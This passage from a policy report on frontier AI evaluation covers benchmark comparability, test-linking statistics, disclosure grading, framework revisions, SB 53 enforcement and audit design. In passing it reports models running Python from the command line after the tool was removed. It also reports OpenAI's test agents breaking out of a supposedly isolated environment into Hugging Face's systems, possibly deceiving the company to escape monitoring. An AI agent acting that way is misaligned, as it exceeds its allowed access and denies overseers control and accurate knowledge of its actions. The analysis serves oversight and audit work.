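Settings can still affect scores. Epoch AI found differences of up to 15 points between scaffolds, whereas the institutes made smaller changes that the models could often work around. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python programs, for example, the models ran Python from the command line instead. The models also had low scores on Cybench, and stronger models may make better use of a large budget. UK AISI has since reported that larger budgets raise success rates on cyber tasks.

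The number of attempts clearly mattered for scores based on a model's best attempt. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not others. All 45 would count as solved if a company reported the best attempt at each task, but each would count only partly if it reported the average.

The other half of the exercise tested whether agents would help with fraud or leak private information in nine languages. UK AISI reports a pass rate of about 57% for the safer model in its best language, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that used ordinary conversations. Agents may be less safe than chatbots, but the models, topics and amounts of data also changed, so the network of institutes couldn't cleanly compare its own exercises.

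The exercise measured the effect of individual settings better than disagreement between teams, because the institutes divided the work. A more direct test of disagreement would give three institutes the same model and written protocol, and forbid them to consult one another until they finished. If their scores differed by ten points, a rule that relied on companies following that protocol would need more detail.

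### Linking different tests statistically

Statistics can help when models have taken different tests, as long as some other models have taken both. The usual method is item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who answered different questions. In a common version, the chance that a model gets a question right is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The same formula can describe a whole benchmark, with P as the expected score.

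Suppose model X scores 60% on a hacking test called P1, and model Y scores 60% on another called P2. A reference model scored 40% on P1 and 70% on P2. If we set the reference model's ability at 0 and a at 1 for both tests, we can rearrange the formula as θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P)) and get a difficulty of 0.405 for P1 and −0.847 for P2. A score of 60% puts a model's ability 0.405 above the test's difficulty, so X's ability is about 0.81 and Y's is about −0.44.

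| Model | Score on P1 | Score on P2 | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 70% | 0 |
| X | 60% | 84% (predicted) | 0.81 |
| Y | 30% (predicted) | 60% | −0.44 |

X comes out well ahead, even though the two reported scores were the same. But linking the tests through a reference model adds uncertainty, because luck affects that model's scores too. If each test had 200 questions, X's lead of 1.25 would have a margin of error of about 0.58, roughly 1.4 times the margin if both models had taken the same test. The example also assumes that both tests separate strong and weak models equally sharply. Checking this would require several reference models.

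The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the work by Ho and colleagues described earlier, applies this idea to dozens of benchmarks and fits one curve to each. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7) and o3 a score of 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). These intervals don't overlap, so the index separates the two models, which tied on OpenAI's version of the virology test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6, and its interval overlaps both of theirs. If the intervals for newer models are about as wide, GPT-6 Astra's lead of 166 to 164 over Claude Fable 5.1 is too small to show which is more capable.

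Alexander Barry has made a Bayesian version of the index. It starts with a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty, then uses the scores to narrow that range, so it shows how uncertain each estimate remains. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilt this version with four abilities instead of one: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-and-answer tests. Four of the ten runs placed human skill levels somewhat differently from the rest, so some forecasts of when AI would overtake people shifted by months or years.

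NIST has tried a related method, fitting statistical models to the results of 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks to estimate how hard each question was and how good each model was. NIST found that this often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Estimates for individual questions could also help benchmark makers find faulty ones, since a question that weak models pass and strong models fail is probably faulty.

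These methods are much less useful for measuring the narrow skills that worry security officials. A general index reflects what most benchmarks measure, so a model could be unusually good at designing toxins without scoring much higher on the index. None of the four abilities in the Bayesian rebuild is close to weapons development either. Equal gaps on the scale also don't necessarily represent equal gaps in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the modelling assumptions determine how far apart the scores are.

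Officials could instead build a separate scale for each threat, but that would require running some of the same tests on several companies' models. DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks, could be one such test. Scale AI published it with CAISSI in October 2026 to help government agencies judge models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). If every developer ran DualChem alongside its own chemistry tests, statisticians could estimate how hard each private test was. Even then, they could link only tests that measure the same ability, so they could not put written questions and laboratory trials on one scale.

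### A minimum set of fields

A reporting rule could use fewer criteria than STREAM's 28 and still make scores easier to compare. The table lists a shorter set, with the evidence for each field.

| Field | Why an official needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, host and safeguards | Safeguards can lower a score, and hosts may run the same model differently |
| Benchmark version, answer format and questions left out | o3 and o1 tied in one format of the virology test but not in the other |
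| Grading method and any check against human graders | AI graders can favour models from their own family |
| Tools, reasoning effort, temperature, and token and memory limits | Changing the scaffold alone moved some scores by 15 points |
| Attempts per question and how they became one score | Model F's results on 45 of 79 tasks varied between attempts |
| Fixed-settings score and best-effort score | One allows comparison, and the other estimates what the model can do |
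| Settings tried, and the questions used for tuning | Tuning on the final questions inflates the score |
| Number of questions and margin of error | Small gaps on small tests may be luck |
| Score of a shared reference model | It shows how much the set-up helps or hurts |
| Refusals, runs cut short and cheating found | Each can change a score without any change in ability |

Developers should already have all of this information except the reference score and perhaps the second of the two main scores. For many tests, the exact prompts matter less than the tools, so a company could give the prompts to the regulator and leave them out of the public report. It should also give the regulator the result for each question, which statisticians need to estimate how difficult each question was.

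If legislators wanted an even shorter list, the reference score would be one of the last fields to drop. An official can see from the descriptions of tools and limits that two set-ups differed, but needs a score from the same model in both to get an idea of how much the difference mattered.

### Old tests and new ones

A regulator that wants to track a danger over several years needs a test that stays the same. But fixed tests become less useful over time, and scores on a new test can't be used to extend the old trend.

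Replacing part of the test each year is a reasonable compromise. If the regulator replaced a randomly chosen fifth of the questions annually, about half of the original ones would remain after three years (0.8^3 = 51%). Comparing the scores of models that took both the old and new versions would show whether the new questions were harder. Errors in these comparisons would build up over time. If each year's comparison added an independent error of 2 points, comparing scores four years apart would involve an error of about 4 points (2 × √4).

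The regulator could reduce that error by running the same reference models on every new version of the test. This is easy with open models, but developers withdraw old closed models from service. A reporting law could require developers to keep a few retired models available for official testing. Otherwise, once the old test was no longer useful, nobody could measure how much more dangerous new models were than the ones they replaced.

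## What risk disclosures have contained and how they can be audited

Even if test scores were comparable, officials would have to decide whether to believe the rest of a company's report. Outside reviewers have graded what developers publish, but a good grade can mean that a company is open, that it has promised a lot, or that experts approve of its conduct.

### What the published grades measure

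*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies' openness on 100 indicators, each covering something a company could disclose. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 operations) but not in 2025.

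The companies disclosed more about their tests, but often too little for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers added indicators and raised the standard for several others, according to the project's summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score much higher. A low score may therefore mean that a company withholds information, or just that it didn't take part. A high score shows only that the information is public, so a company with a dangerous model could still score 95 if it described the danger fully.

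*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI, graded companies' promises instead, scoring 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so most could improve greatly by adopting one another's practices. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

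These scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it. Some companies may also promise less than they do, especially now that California can fine them for breaking their own frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to grading conduct. Seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including public documents, benchmark results and companies' survey answers. They graded six domains, four of which appear below with the overall grade. "Existential safety" roughly means having a credible plan for keeping control of much more capable AI.

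| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- | F |
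| Mistral | F | F | F | D- | F |

On the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, every company scored higher on information sharing than on existential safety, and Anthropic's two grades were two full letters apart. Because the same panel gave both grades, the gap is fairly good evidence that a company can be open about its work without having a convincing safety plan.

The grades are still opinions, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give the evidence. The institute publishes only the averages, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute also campaigns for strict limits on AI. Someone who thinks existential risk is remote would probably give some of these companies much better grades.

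None of these studies can show whether the new reporting laws have made AI safer. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded it was too early to tell. Outsiders also can't grade the reports that companies send confidentially to California or the EU's AI Office. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which examines what 13 organisations publish about their models' effects, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. It reviews more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

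### Promises that change without notice

A framework's grade can go out of date when the company revises the framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions. For each material change, Zhu checked whether a reader could learn from the company's account of the revision alone that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64% of the changes, a reader could not. In 34% of all material changes, the account named the commitment or its general type but not what had happened to it, and in another 30% it didn't mention the change even in general terms.

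Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Companies did not identify 70% of the weakened commitments in their accounts of the changes, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. The three-quarters figure covers only commitments in the older versions, so a company could have weakened some of its commitments while adding strong new ones.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. A Claude model made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did the first round of classification. Zhu then reviewed about a third of the entries individually, and no other person classified them independently.

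A simple remedy is to publish a marked-up copy showing every change, as Anthropic did for five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu checked one of these revisions in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The marked-up copy showed all five, but someone who read only Anthropic's summaries would have missed two. xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions.

Anthropic has been less open about the Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it uses to comply with SB 53. The company lists the changes between four versions but has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can't check the list. SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework, but not a list of the changes. Zhu would require such a list. A rule that companies keep old versions online would burden them very little and let anyone check the changes.

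### Alleged breaches and enforcement

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the company's first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards against behaviour such as deception and sabotage at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

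OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and its tests suggested this model could not. But it accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of independent work. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no public ruling has settled the dispute.

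The accusation is evidence that disclosure is useful, because the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's published framework with its published report on the model. But nobody outside the company could check how independently the model worked.

A larger set of investigations followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In August, attorneys general from 15 states wrote to the company, objecting that it had never confirmed that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The Iowa Attorney General also called OpenAI's public response vague and said the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws.

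California opened its own investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Reports of a Federal Trade Commission probe into OpenAI and other developers appeared at about the same time (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

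In mid-November, California sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also calls the company a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). These are still allegations. Public nuisance claims long predate SB 53, so the state can pursue one whether or not OpenAI broke that reporting law.

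SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, since there is no report that it hurt anyone. California could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to escape monitoring, but it would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Following the rules and having good rules

Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions to enforce SB 53. Regular audits would give officials another way to find breaches. The law firm ZwillGen points out that California left out of SB 53 the annual audits that SB 1047 would have required. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 therefore provides only "disclosure of intent", not verified compliance.

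A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass one every year. An adequacy assessment checks whether the framework is good enough. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a compliance auditor would ask whether OpenAI's framework required the extra safeguards and whether OpenAI had used them. An adequacy assessor would ask whether releasing the model without them was too dangerous, whatever the framework required.

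Illinois already requires third-party audits, which goes further than the other state laws, which CSIS describes as modest measures that mirror industry practice. The FRONTIER Act would require a compliance audit of large developers and add an adequacy assessment for very large ones. A compliance auditor would report any material departures from the developer's framework, the developer's reasons for them, and whether the senior staff responsible for the framework had enough authority to carry it out.

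Under the bill's adequacy test, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two assessors agree that a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and that a disaster would cost $2 trillion. The one who puts the chance of disaster at 1% calculates an expected loss of $20 billion and passes the model, while the one who puts it at 4% calculates a loss of $80 billion and fails it. Nobody can measure such small chances well, so compliance audits will probably be more consistent than adequacy audits, even though adequacy is closer to what the public wants to know.

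In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At level 2, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 3, they would take even less on trust. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

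They recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading companies, but don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. Even the best audit they expect in the near future could therefore miss a deliberate, well-organised lie. Officials could still use such an audit to find mistakes, neglected safeguards and broken promises, which are probably more common.

### What an auditor would need to see

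To check a compute figure, an auditor would need the training records described earlier, but not the weights. The main risk is that the company leaves out a training run, so the auditor should start from a record of everything the company's chips did.

A test result takes more specialised knowledge to check. Suppose a company ran a hacking test 300 times and graded 10% of the runs wrongly. An auditor who regraded 30 runs at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9^30). The company could defeat this check by handing over only the runs it wanted checked, so the auditor should pick the runs from an automatic log of all 300. The auditor should also repeat some runs on the version of the model without safeguards, probably on the company's own computers so that the weights never leave them.

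An auditor checking safeguards needs a full list of the ways people can reach the model. Someone who tested only Anthropic's public products in 2025 could have found its biology filters working and never learned that they were off for contractors. With the list, a security tester could use each route to send harmless messages that the filters should block, and then search the company's records for periods when the filters had stopped running. The tester would need access to live systems as well as documents.

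Incidents are the hardest item to verify, because an auditor has to look for events that the company may not have noticed. The attorneys general cited a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not notice its agents' activity for a week. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can report an incident long after it happened without breaking the rule. An auditor could stage a harmless incident, such as having a test agent contact a forbidden address, and time how long the staff take to notice. The auditor could also look for unreported incidents by checking security logs and complaints from outsiders and by interviewing staff privately.

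### The dispute over contact with METR

Interviews work only if employees know what they may tell an evaluator, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how this can go wrong. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

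The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

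Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Korbak may have shared something that OpenAI had good reason to protect, and METR may have needed it to judge a model properly. Brundage and colleagues, who include three METR employees, had pointed out in January that companies usually give evaluators confidential access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They call for standard terms of engagement.

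Such terms could specify what staff may show an auditor, how they must send it and who decides in doubtful cases. A law could then forbid companies from punishing employees who stay within those terms. A company could still discipline someone who sent secrets by an unapproved route, but it could not make up the rule afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to a company's "personnel", but that access is of little use if employees think they could be fired for an honest answer.

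### Too few auditors, paid by the companies

There may not be enough qualified people to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues worry that rapid growth in auditing could lower its quality or turn it into a box-ticking exercise, and they propose an accreditation programme. Experts also often move between companies, research groups and governments. For example, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that since working on the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI and Michael Chen has joined the California office that receives companies' reports. They write that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

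The FRONTIER Act allows for this shortage by delaying the adequacy assessments. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives Commerce 180 days to write licensing rules. Very large developers would have to hire an assessor within a year of Commerce licensing the first organisation able to take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and Commerce granted that licence the day the rules were due, developers would have until about the end of June 2028. The assessor could hire specialists for parts of the work, and Congress would get a yearly report on whether there were enough licensed organisations and how independent they were. Because the heaviest duties would fall on about five companies, a few good teams might be enough at first.

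Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would still pay their own auditors, but payment for a compliance audit could not depend on the result, and neither side could own a stake in the other. An auditor might still go easy on a client to keep the contract, as it might under the similar payment rule in Anthropic's draft bill. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods before people move between the industry and auditing, and an "auditor of auditors" like the body that oversees accountants of listed US companies. They also want auditors to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on their clients. For example, every large developer could pay into a fund from which the regulator chose and paid the auditors. This would give officials more influence over auditors, which would worry people who distrust the government.

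The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without that protection, few organisations might be willing to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But the protection would also remove one reason for assessors to be careful, making the threat of losing their licence more important. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

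Giving auditors deep access would also increase the risk of leaks. Companies already let financial auditors, potential buyers and outside security testers see sensitive material under strict conditions. AI companies could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive records on site, while the rest work from summaries.

Developers could also use security rules to obstruct an audit. The FRONTIER Act would let them restrict compliance auditors' note-taking or forbid them to copy material, without requiring these limits to be reasonable. Limits on adequacy assessors would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information, and assessors would have to report any that seriously restricted their work. Congress could apply the same conditions to compliance audits, so that when an auditor reported no problems, readers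 would know whether its work had been seriously restricted.
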